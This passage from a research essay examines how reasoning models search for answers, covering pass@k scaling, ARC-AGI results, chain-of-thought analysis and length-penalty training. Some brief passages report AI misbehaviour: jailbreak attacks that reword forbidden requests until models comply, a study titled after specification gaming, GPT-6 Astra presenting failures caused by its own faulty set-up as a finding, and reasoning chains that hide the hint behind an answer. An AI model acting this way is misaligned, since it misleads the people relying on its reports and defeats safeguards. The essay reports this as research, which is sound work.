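The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(*b*), which does not depend on *k*, so the average failure falls as *k*^(−*b*). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions. If the average follows a power law, the success rates near zero must have this distribution.

Halving the failures takes 2^(1/*b*) times as many attempts. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *b* is 1 and it takes twice as many attempts. With *b* = 0.2, it takes 32 times as many. The two o3-preview scores on the private puzzles would fit *b* ≈ 0.13, so halving the failures again would take about 200 times as many attempts, at close to a million dollars per puzzle. Two scores are too few to establish a power law, and this calculation also assumes that the system would pick out the right answers.

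The power law fails when a test has no very hard problems. Schaeffer and colleagues studied data on jailbreaking, where an attacker keeps rewording a forbidden request until the model complies. The attacks' average failure rate followed a power law against most models, but it fell faster than any power law against Llama 3 8B because the attacks succeeded on every request within the budget.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derived differently that coverage grows linearly with the logarithm of computation, by modeling a reasoner that moves at random through a graph of learned skills. Both explanations describe the middle of the curve, but neither guarantees that the growth continues, since coverage cannot exceed 100% and a test may contain problems that a model will never solve.

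### How far ahead a curve can be extended

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that 16 attempts per problem generally can't determine pass@1,000, however many problems the test contains. Success counts from *n* attempts determine only the first *n* moments (numerical features) of the distribution of success rates. Pass@k depends on the first *k* moments, so when *k* exceeds *n*, some of the necessary information is missing. Adding problems makes the estimates of the first *n* moments more precise but does not supply the rest.

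In one of their examples, two distributions of success rates predict exactly the same results for 64 attempts on every problem. Beyond 64 attempts, the average failure rate keeps falling as 1/(*k* + 1) under one distribution but eventually falls exponentially under the other.

They also measured this difficulty on the public data of Brown and colleagues, which has 10,000 attempts per problem. They assumed an evaluator had seen only 16 attempts at each of an unlimited number of similar problems. For Llama-3-70B on competition mathematics, the highest failure rate at 1,000 attempts compatible with those results was more than 2,600 times the lowest. On one of the four datasets the ratio was only 1.5, so the size of the difficulty depends on the dataset.

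Forecasts therefore depend on an assumption about the unsolved problems, such as the beta distribution used by Kazdan and colleagues. Singh and Singh found that, under one way of estimating the true success rates, this distribution understated the remaining failures on a set of school mathematics problems by a factor of at least 85. They do not reject such forecasts, but argue that researchers should also publish the range of values compatible with the data.

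### More than a million attempts

The largest recent collection, which Hariri and colleagues released in August 2026, contains 1,403,520 attempts by open models. In one part, 20 model configurations each made 80 attempts at each of 120 competition mathematics problems. The median configuration solved 56% of the problems on a single attempt and 82% at least once in 80, an average gain of about four percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled. Only 15% of the problems were solved on all 80 attempts.

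Another part varies both the reasoning effort and the number of attempts. The smaller gpt-oss model, with 20 billion parameters, attempted each of 186 newer competition problems 80 times at each effort level. A second model then scored every answer without seeing the solution, and the highest-scoring answer counted as the submission.

| Reasoning effort | Solved at least once in 80 attempts | Correct submission |
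|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| Medium | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| High | 93.5% | 81.7% |

The model solved 36 more problems at medium effort than at low effort, even though it had 80 low-effort attempts at each problem. Longer thinking therefore reached answers that repeated short thinking had missed. The model solved only three more problems at high effort than at medium, which is within the uncertainty. At high effort, 16% of attempts hit the limit of 81,920 tokens, while none did at low effort.

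Eighty attempts at medium effort use more tokens than eighty at low effort, so the table does not show which setting makes better use of a fixed token budget. At equal tokens, low effort might do better on the easier problems.

### Bigger problems and bigger models

Models also need more tokens as problems get larger. Laber, Shafi and colleagues measured this in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026). They tested five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 reasoning model. The models added up lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, decided whether a string contained an even or odd number of ones, and looked up an item in a list. The problems had between 2 and 500 elements.

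In all four tasks, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem, down to a floor. For addition, the scale of the decline was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, as if they made a fatal mistake about once in every 26 and 364 additions, respectively. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied this scale by about 1.6.

An exponential decline makes repeated sampling inefficient. If attempts are independent, and ignoring the floor, the smallest model needs ten times as many attempts for every 61 numbers added to the list. A model 47 times as large gets about 14 times as far with a single attempt.

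Among correct answers, length grew with problem size in much the same way at every model size, so larger models were no more token-efficient. Laber and colleagues suggest that this may be because a sum needs a certain number of operations whichever model does it, or because training rewarded correctness but not brevity. Their models also came from two families of base model, which may have made the comparison less clear. These tasks need no search, since a known procedure solves every instance.

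A larger model can still use fewer tokens per solved problem, because it wastes fewer on failures. *LARK* (2026) gives an example from November, in which models wrote machine-checked proofs about small programs for graphics chips. GLM 5.3, the largest of the three models whose sizes are public, used 369 million input tokens per program, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the smallest, used 404 million. But GLM 5.3 proved 19 programs and the DeepSeek model six, so the DeepSeek model used about 3.5 times as many input tokens per proof. Laber and colleagues looked only at correct answers, so they missed this saving. The DeepSeek model was still cheaper, at $39 per proof against $73, because its tokens cost less.

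### When reasoning doesn't help

Reasoning can lower accuracy on some kinds of problems. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if". They trained two versions of each model to judge whether a statement was true, one that wrote out a proof first and one that answered immediately. Both were trained on statements with short proofs and then tested on statements with longer ones.

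Which version did better depended on the task. The version that wrote proofs usually did better on broad, shallow sets, which had many different statements that each needed few steps. Other sets were narrow and deep, with little variety but long proofs. The deepest set consisted of variations on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. On this set, the version that answered at once did better by as much as 50 percentage points.

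The models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, but on deep problems they often never reached a verdict, much like o3 at high effort. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary on the Kempner Institute's blog, Tong and Çakar attribute this failure to long traces, which they say dilute the information the model needs. They support this explanation with a theory of a simpler task. The models learned by copying proofs from a fixed search procedure, without reinforcement learning, so a model that has learned by trial and error when to stop might do better.

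Some tasks may not provide the information needed for a better answer. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, asked models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google to rank 100 American stocks on each of 241 trading days in 2024. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest. The study compared low reasoning effort with no reasoning, or with Google's minimal setting, on price data, on news, and on news with the company names removed.

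None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs. Six estimates were positive and three negative, and every confidence interval included zero. The largest estimate was a gain of 0.06 percentage points a day, with an interval from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.20, which is too wide to rule out a useful effect. When Chen and Wang repeated the test three times on 48 of the days, low effort made DeepSeek's results reliably worse on news without names. DeepSeek's results did not rise steadily with effort across four effort levels.

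The test of OpenAI's model was also weak, because the model hardly reasoned. At low effort, it used about 371,000 reasoning tokens in total, or some 90 per request, while DeepSeek used 269 million. The lack of improvement in OpenAI's model may therefore be weak evidence of what long thinking would do. DeepSeek's result is better evidence that more thinking did not extract a signal from the data.

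### Why a curve goes flat

A curve of problems solved against attempts can flatten because the model has no workable idea for the remaining problems, or because it keeps returning to the same few ideas although it could produce others. If the curve counts submitted answers, it can also flatten because the system finds correct answers but fails to choose them. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the curve alone usually doesn't show which cause applies.

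Failures of choice are the easiest to detect, by comparing the submitted answers with the coverage that a perfect verifier would give. When Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 attempts, while their best method for choosing an answer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Hariri and colleagues found a smaller gap with newer models. Of their 20 configurations, the one with the highest single-attempt accuracy, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had a correct answer among its 80 attempts for 91.7% of the problems, and voting picked the right one for 78.3%. When they instead chose the answer with the highest average token probability, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 65.8% as attempts accumulated.

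Showing that a model has run out of ideas requires repeated attempts at the problems it hasn't solved. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the research group Epoch AI ran this test on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems the model had failed in every earlier run, and GPT-5 solved none. By the rule of three, 1,000 straight failures put the average success rate on these problems below about 0.3%. After pooling every run by every model it had tested, Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved at least once would probably level off below 70%.

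That ceiling applied to the models of the time. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro then solved four problems from the hardest section that no model had solved in any run, bringing the total to 17 of 48. A single run of GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38% of that section, as did ten pooled runs of the ordinary GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Similarly, the low-effort runs of gpt-oss covered 73% of problems after 80 attempts, but the same model could solve many of the remaining problems when it thought for longer.

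Repeated ideas are the hardest to identify, because pass@k scores 80 failures that share one idea the same as 80 failures with different ideas. A count of successes can also hide partial progress. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki examined eleven independent attempts at a problem whose solution had seven steps. Only one attempt was correct, but together the eleven covered most of the steps. Fresh attempts are a slow way to search such a problem because, as Wolf and colleagues noted, each one has to get every step right on its own.

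The score table does not show which of these explanations accounts for the puzzles o3-preview missed. The larger run failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find straightforward. ARC Prize published the attempts, so anyone can check whether the correct grid appeared among the samples and how many different wrong grids appeared with it. Learning which rules the model considered and abandoned would require its chains of thought.

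## What do models try during a long chain of thought?

A chain of thought is the closest thing to a record of which candidate solutions a model considered and abandoned. To use it as evidence, researchers have to find each candidate in the text, check it and note where it appeared.

### Finding the candidates

Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on the 2×2 puzzle. It proposes the bottom-left rule at token 100 and rejects it, proposes the left-column rule at token 250 and rejects it because it leaves the test grid empty, and reaches the one-colour rule at token 400. It uses the other 600 tokens to recheck its answer and try a rule about symmetry. With a verifier, a researcher can show that the model tried four candidates and that the third, which first appeared 40% of the way through, was right, whereas pass@k would record only that the attempt succeeded.

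Extraction is easiest when an answer has a fixed format that a program can find and test. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) used four puzzles whose answers are lists of moves. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of checkers along a line. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

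Adding pieces made each puzzle harder without changing its rules. With *n* disks, Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. The model was instructed to write out the complete list of moves for any solution it explored. A simulator played every list and recorded whether it worked, which move broke the rules if it didn't, and how far through the chain the list appeared. This method did not count ideas that the model considered without writing a full list of moves.

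For this analysis the researchers read the chains of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On Tower of Hanoi the pattern depended on the number of disks:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Candidate solutions over the course of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1–15 | Often right early on, less accurate later |
| 5–7 | 31–127 | Slightly more accurate later |
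| 8 or more | 255 or more | Almost never right |

Across the four puzzles, the model often found the right answer early on easy problems, then went on to explore wrong ones. On moderately hard problems, it usually explored wrong answers before finding the right one. On the hardest problems, it often settled on an early wrong answer and used up its remaining tokens without finding a right one.

The researchers also counted thinking tokens for five reasoning models. The counts rose as the puzzles grew, then fell at about the size where accuracy reached zero, although the models mostly had plenty of their token allowance left. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the counts fell because the models stopped looking for a solution, the models searched less on the puzzles they had not solved.

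### What survives the criticism

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, that the apparent collapse came from the design of the experiment. The clearest error was in River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had scored every attempt at those sizes as a failure. The Apple team dropped those sizes from a revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and pointed out that the models mostly began to fail at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

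The second objection was length. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for the 12-disk solution (about 41,000 tokens) but not the 13-disk one (about 82,000). Lawsen also cited a replication in which a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". But as Lawsen acknowledged, the models failed well before the limit. The nine-disk solution needs only about 5,000 tokens. The revised Apple paper adds that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, so in those cases the models wrote a wrong list rather than stopping partway through a correct one.

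Lawsen's third point matters most for the study of search. When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate, but the result is plausible because the standard method for Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and requires no search. The Apple team also found that giving the models the algorithm did not improve accuracy, so finding the method can't have been the obstacle. The models were failing to carry out a long procedure without error, as the models in Laber and colleagues' study did when they added long lists of numbers.

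The Tower of Hanoi collapse is therefore weak evidence of how widely models search. River Crossing with three to five pairs is a better test, since the solutions are short and the player has real choices to make. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule in that puzzle by about the fourth move. The Apple team suspected that few examples of the larger versions appeared in its training data. Token counts did fall, but a model could write a shorter chain either because it gave up or because it recognised the method and declined to write out a thousand moves.

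Neither objection applies to the finding that, on easy puzzles, models reached the right answer early and kept going. But that finding is about models from early 2025, and the broader conclusion about their limits soon looked outdated. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that reasoning models were soon winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

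### When the answer comes early

Researchers say a model is overthinking when it keeps working after it has found the right answer. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's more computation-heavy mode, may have done this on ARC-AGI puzzle 4cd1b7b2. In ARC Prize's comparison, it used 138,000 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Pro used 96. We can't tell from these totals whether Deep Think found the rule in the first hundred tokens and checked it for the rest, or went through dozens of other rules first.

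Published fragments of other chains show models proposing and testing candidates, much as the search description suggests. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 found that its current solution broke a requirement of the puzzle and set out to "explore alternative arrangements". In another, Alibaba's QwQ 32B guessed that the output repeated each input row three times, then checked the guess against the third output row.

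A model can also begin a chain with most candidates already excluded. Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, as in the standard ARC colour scheme, although ARC Prize's instructions did not mention ARC or colours. The model had evidently learned the format in training. A model that recognises an ARC task can start from the kinds of rule that ARC tasks use, so a short chain may reflect familiarity with the puzzle type more than skill at searching.

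It is usually clear only afterwards whether the extra tokens were wasted. On the 2×2 puzzle, a model that submits the left-column rule as soon as it fits will be wrong, while one that habitually keeps reasoning has a chance to notice the empty test grid. When the first rule happens to be right, the same habit uses 600 unnecessary tokens. To reduce overthinking without losing those corrections, a model must judge how likely its current answer is to be wrong.

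### Matching the method to the size of the space

Some models adjust how they search. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models a table of trials, each listing the values of up to 16 on-off variables and an outcome. Two of the variables determined the outcome through a rule stated in advance, such as "both are on", and the model had to say which two. Sixteen variables make 120 pairs, few enough for one chain to check them all.

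The two natural methods are to check one pair at a time against every trial, or to take one trial at a time and eliminate every pair it contradicts. An AI judge sorted the chains of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 by method, agreeing with human labels on 86% of a test sample. Both models mostly checked pairs one by one when there were very few variables, and moved toward elimination as the number of pairs grew.

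The shift also depended on the rule. If 8 of the 16 variables are on in a trial and the outcome is positive, the rule "both are on" leaves only the 28 pairs among those eight, while "exactly one is on" leaves 64 pairs. Elimination narrows the candidates more slowly under the second rule, and Qwen3 hardly used it there, while DeepSeek-R1 used it less than under the other rules. The reasoning models stayed close to perfect accuracy throughout, and nobody had rewarded them for saving effort on this task.

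This is good evidence that a chain of thought can carry out a systematic search when the candidates form a short, explicit list, but few real problems come with such a list. The choice of method also varied considerably between attempts, and the number of pairs and the number of trials together accounted for only a modest part of that variation.

### Dropping a good idea too soon

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (January 2025), Wang and colleagues described the opposite problem to overthinking, which they called underthinking. They tested two open reasoning models on three sets of difficult questions and found that wrong answers were associated with frequent switches between lines of thought. Failed chains often contained a promising line that the model had dropped before following it through.

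Their measure of underthinking, like the Apple analysis, is based on a position in the chain of thought, but it applies to failed attempts. If a wrong answer took 10,000 tokens and the first line of thought that could have led to the right answer ended at token 1,000, the attempt scores 0.9 because the other 90% of the tokens contributed nothing. An attempt with no workable idea scores zero, because the model had nothing to abandon.

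Hard problems could cause both the switching and the failures, but Wang and colleagues also intervened by lowering the probability of words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", while the model was writing. Accuracy rose without any retraining, so at least some of the switches had been mistakes.

Models working on longer projects show a similar lapse. In a 2026 experiment posted on LessWrong, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, models tried to shorten the training time of an image classifier. Claude Fable set a new record with progressive resizing, which trains on smaller images early on. Two other models also considered that idea, and one version of Claude Opus listed it as a possible speed-up, but neither tried it. Every one of their runs made most of its gains by shortening the training schedule. Counting the ideas these models wrote down would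 overstate how widely they searched.

### 160 games of ARC-AGI-3

The third version of ARC-AGI makes it easier to see when a model names an idea but doesn't test it. It has 135 small games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what each control does, what the goal is and how one level leads to the next, so the record includes the model's actions as well as its text.

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43% on the benchmark, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They identified three common ways the models failed.

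The most frequent failure was noticing what a control did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus had learned by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. These were all the pieces it needed, but its chain of thought never combined them into the required strategy, which was to turn the container the right way and then dip it to reproduce the target picture.

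The second failure was to mistake the game for a familiar one. The models interpreted what they saw as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Breakout or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, and used its actions to test ideas that would make sense only in Breakout. A strong prior saves tokens when it points to the right part of the search space, but here it kept the search in the wrong part.

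The third was to win a level with a wrong theory of the game. Opus solved the first level of one game in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character, a mistake that did not matter on that level. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept its theory, concluded that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered. As with the left-column rule, a wrong theory had passed an incomplete check, in this case the first level.

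The two models also made different kinds of errors. Opus tended to settle quickly on one theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 produced a wider range of hypotheses and was more likely to mention the right one, but less likely to turn it into a plan. In a game built on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect but then moved on to guesses based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Opus identified the mirror almost at once and cleared the first level. In the second level, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but then turned to theories involving rules the game did not have.

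GPT-5.5's behaviour is close to what Wang and colleagues called underthinking, though the model is more than a year newer than the ones they studied. GPT-5.5 considered more hypotheses than Opus, yet both scored below half a percent, which shows why strategy coverage alone is a poor target. These findings describe two models from the spring of 2026. Scores on the benchmark have since risen steeply, to 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra according to Latent Space, although MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis* notes that the older models were tested under less favourable conditions.

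### First attempts at real work

Research tasks, unlike games and puzzles, often have no definite solution, so the model has to decide for itself when it has looked at enough options. Epoch AI has been testing models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and having people grade the results by the standard they apply to employees. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

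On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also had trouble identifying which findings mattered, and preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes the first two problems harder to fix, because a model that rates its first draft too highly has no reason to look for another, even with more tokens.

In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It should have considered that the set-up might be at fault, which it could easily have checked by raising the limit and running the experiment again.

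In another Epoch AI test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents for a new idea to improve a training method, and compared the results with a recent human technique that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. One technique is a small sample, and an agent might well find something valuable that doesn't resemble it. But the agents could run experiments to see what worked, so the lack of a verifier doesn't explain the shortfall.

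*Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) provides evidence that agents get stuck in one area. It studied agents that repeatedly propose a solution, test it and use the result to plan the next. Separate runs of the same agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and the gaps persisted after considerable extra computation. Grouping the solutions by how similarly they behaved showed that each run stayed within a limited region, which Papailiopoulos calls an idea basin. A flat curve of scores can't reveal this pattern. The agent could produce better ideas, as other runs showed, but a run that started in a poor region kept refining what it already had.

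### What a trace leaves out

All of this depends on the text being a fair record, but researchers first need access to it. Companies often withhold the full chain of thought and show a summary instead. A summary can preserve the main argument while omitting how many candidates the model considered, the order in which they appeared and how long it spent on each, which a study of search needs. The Apple team picked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 because they could read those models' chains of thought. For o3-mini, they could measure only accuracy and token counts.

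ARC Prize had the same problem with GPT-5.5, which did not return its reasoning in the standard test. The staff therefore analysed a separate run in a mode designed to get the model to state explicitly what it thought was happening and what it planned to try next. The official score comes from the standard run. Asking a model to describe its interpretations may well lead it to produce more of them, so the mode could partly explain GPT-5.5's wide range of hypotheses.

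Even a complete chain can omit candidates. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* found that a model's internal state can shift from one option to another with no visible text, and the final choice may rest on something the model never wrote down. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested for this by inserting hints into questions and examining cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the chain gave another route to the answer.

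A count of the candidates in a trace can also be too high, because a chain may list ideas that had no influence on the outcome, such as the resizing idea that Opus listed but never pursued. Kambhampati and colleagues object for related reasons to treating such text as the model's thinking. There is no general correction for counts that are too low or too high.

Records of what a model did are harder to misread than what it wrote. The simulator in the Apple study checked move lists regardless of what the model wrote about them, and ARC-AGI-3 logs every action, so a researcher can see whether a model that named the mirror effect went on to use it. For an agent that runs experiments, the code it executed provides a similar record. These records omit ideas the model rejected without testing, but they show which ones it tested.

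## Are efficiency gains being spent on wider search?

In December 2024 the preview of o3 scored 87.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle, making 1,024 attempts at each one. A year later OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times less. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark, attributes most of the fall in cost to fewer parallel attempts, and so to less search.

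They call this explanation likely, and token prices allow a rough check. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, so its $11.64 bill covers at most 69,000 tokens. The o3 preview used 57 million tokens per puzzle, or about 56,000 per attempt, so GPT-5.2 Pro's bill covers roughly one chain of that length. The price per token had doubled from the $80 per million that ARC Prize assumed for the preview. This check could be wrong because GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens cost 12 times as much as those of the ordinary GPT-5.2, and part of the difference may pay for parallel work that OpenAI does not count in the bill.

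Fewer attempts cannot be the whole explanation, because the score went up. In ARC Prize's test with only six attempts per puzzle, at about $27, the o3 preview scored 15 points lower than GPT-5.2 Pro later did for less than half the cost. OpenAI could drop the extra attempts without losing accuracy because each attempt had become much better.

The factor of 390 also depends on the price assumed for the preview, which was never on sale. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* used the prices of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, and estimated that the six-attempt run cost about $200 per puzzle. That would make the fall in cost nearly 3,000-fold. The drop in tokens, from 57 million to at most 69,000, does not depend on the assumed price.

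### Prices since then

Prices have fallen by about as much again, for a different reason. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model, which DeepSeek released in July 2026, scored 89.0% at two cents per puzzle. Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) lists its price as $0.27 per million output tokens.

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle |
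|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 87.5% | about $4,500 | 57 million |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 | at most 69,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 | at most about 74,000 |

The last token figure is approximate because ARC Prize rounds the cost to the nearest cent. Even so, the two cheaper models had similar token allowances, so the second fall came almost entirely from cheaper tokens. A smaller model, better hardware and a lower profit margin could all have contributed.

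ARC Prize's *Results* shows GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon all scoring 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2026. These scores leave little room for improvement, so any gains from wider search would have to show up on harder problems.

### Where a saving can come from

If a solver keeps trying until a verifier accepts an answer, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. With *L* tokens per attempt and a price of *c* per token, the expected cost of a solution is

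*L* × *c* / *p*.

If a model uses 16,000 tokens per attempt at $10 per million tokens and succeeds 10% of the time, each attempt costs 16 cents and each solution costs $1.60 on average. Halving the length, halving the token price or doubling the success rate would each cut the cost per solution to 80 cents, but they affect search differently. A lower token price doesn't change the search. A higher success rate means the model has to consider fewer wrong candidates. Shortening the chain may remove only repetition, or it may remove the step where the model used to consider a second idea.

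Making fewer attempts uses less compute per problem, but if *p* stays the same, it also lowers the chance of solving the problem.

Using fewer tokens may not save the user money. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of coding tasks and scored two points higher. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra, so the tasks cost about the same.

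### How developers train shorter chains

In its basic form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model no reason to be brief. A correct answer earns 1 whether it took 2,000 tokens or 20,000. Developers who want shorter chains can subtract a charge for length:

reward = *c* − *λL*/*M*

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the number of tokens used, *M* is the maximum allowed, and *λ* sets the size of the length penalty. With *λ* = 0.2 and a limit of 16,000 tokens, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.8 if it uses all 16,000 and 0.95 if it uses 4,000. Training therefore favors the shorter chain unless shortening it lowers the model's chance of success by more than 15 percentage points.

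If the penalty is large enough, the model learns to give up on hard problems, where searching matters most. For example, if it solves a problem 10% of the time with the full allowance, trying earns 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 on average after the penalty, while giving up immediately earns about zero.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published an early version of the length penalty in January 2025 with its model Kimi k1.5. It compared each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem:

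length score = 0.5 − (*L* − *L*min) / (*L*max − *L*min)

*L*min and *L*max are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts in the group. If three attempts use 4,000, 10,000 and 16,000 tokens, their length scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A correct attempt always gets its length score, but a wrong attempt gets its score only when it is negative. Moonshot then added a weighted version of this score to the ordinary reward. It found that the penalty could slow early learning, so it started training without it.

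This formula adds no extra penalty for a problem that always takes a long time. But among attempts at the same problem, one that finds the answer directly scores higher than one that finds it after a detour. On the 2×2 puzzle, a chain that tries the left-column rule, notices the empty test grid and moves on to the one-colour rule scores lower than one that starts with the one-colour rule. Training on many such cases makes detours rarer, including those that would have corrected a wrong first guess on another problem.

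Moonshot reported a related problem in early 2026, in its account of a later model, Kimi K2.5. Models trained under a strict token budget kept writing short chains even when allowed more tokens, so they could not use the extra tokens to solve harder problems. Moonshot's remedy was to alternate between two training phases. In one, a correct answer counts only if it fits a budget based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers to that problem. The other has no budget. Moonshot said this shortened output by a quarter or more with almost no loss of performance. The problem limits how the saved tokens can be used, because a model that can no longer make use of long chains can only generate more short ones.

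### How developers train effort settings

A reasoning-effort setting lets the user choose the length. Aggarwal and Welleck published one way to train this in 2025, in a paper called *L1*. Each training problem came with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, *n*, and the reward was

*c* − *α*|*n* − *L*|.

With their *α* of 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction reduced the reward by 0.3. Because the target varied from problem to problem, the model learned to adjust its length to the instruction. A developer can train named levels the same way, by pairing "low" with a short target or a heavy length penalty and "high" with a long target or a light one. Developers seldom publish which method they use. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts roughly five or six settings for each of the three sizes of GPT-5.6.

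This reward does not require the model to consider more candidates at higher effort. A model can reach its target by exploring a second rule or by checking the first one four times. The extra length helps on hard problems, however the model uses it. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 84.0% at low effort and 89.0% at maximum effort on ARC-AGI-1, and 46.0% and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

### What the saved tokens could buy

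Suppose a solver has 64,000 tokens for each problem and each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success. At 16,000 tokens per attempt, it can make four attempts, and its coverage is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If training shortens each attempt to 4,000 tokens without reducing its accuracy, the solver can make 16 attempts with the same budget, and coverage rises to 81%. If it still makes only four attempts, coverage stays at 34% and it uses a quarter of the tokens.

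Many short chains can match the coverage of fewer long ones even if each is less likely to succeed. Sixteen attempts with a success rate of 2.6% each give the same coverage as four with a rate of 10%. But some problems may need the longer chain. In the gpt-oss experiment, 80 attempts at low effort missed many problems that the same model solved at medium effort.

The increase to 81% also assumes that every problem has the same 10% chance of being solved on each attempt. But a misconception that spoils one of a model's attempts at a puzzle will probably spoil the next, so successes are concentrated on the same problems. Every row below has an average success rate of 10%.

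| How the successes are spread | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance on every problem | 34% | 81% |
| 20% chance on half the problems, none on the rest | 30% | 49% |
| 50% chance on a fifth of the problems, none on the rest | 19% | 20% |
| Certain success on a tenth of the problems, none on the rest | 10% | 10% |

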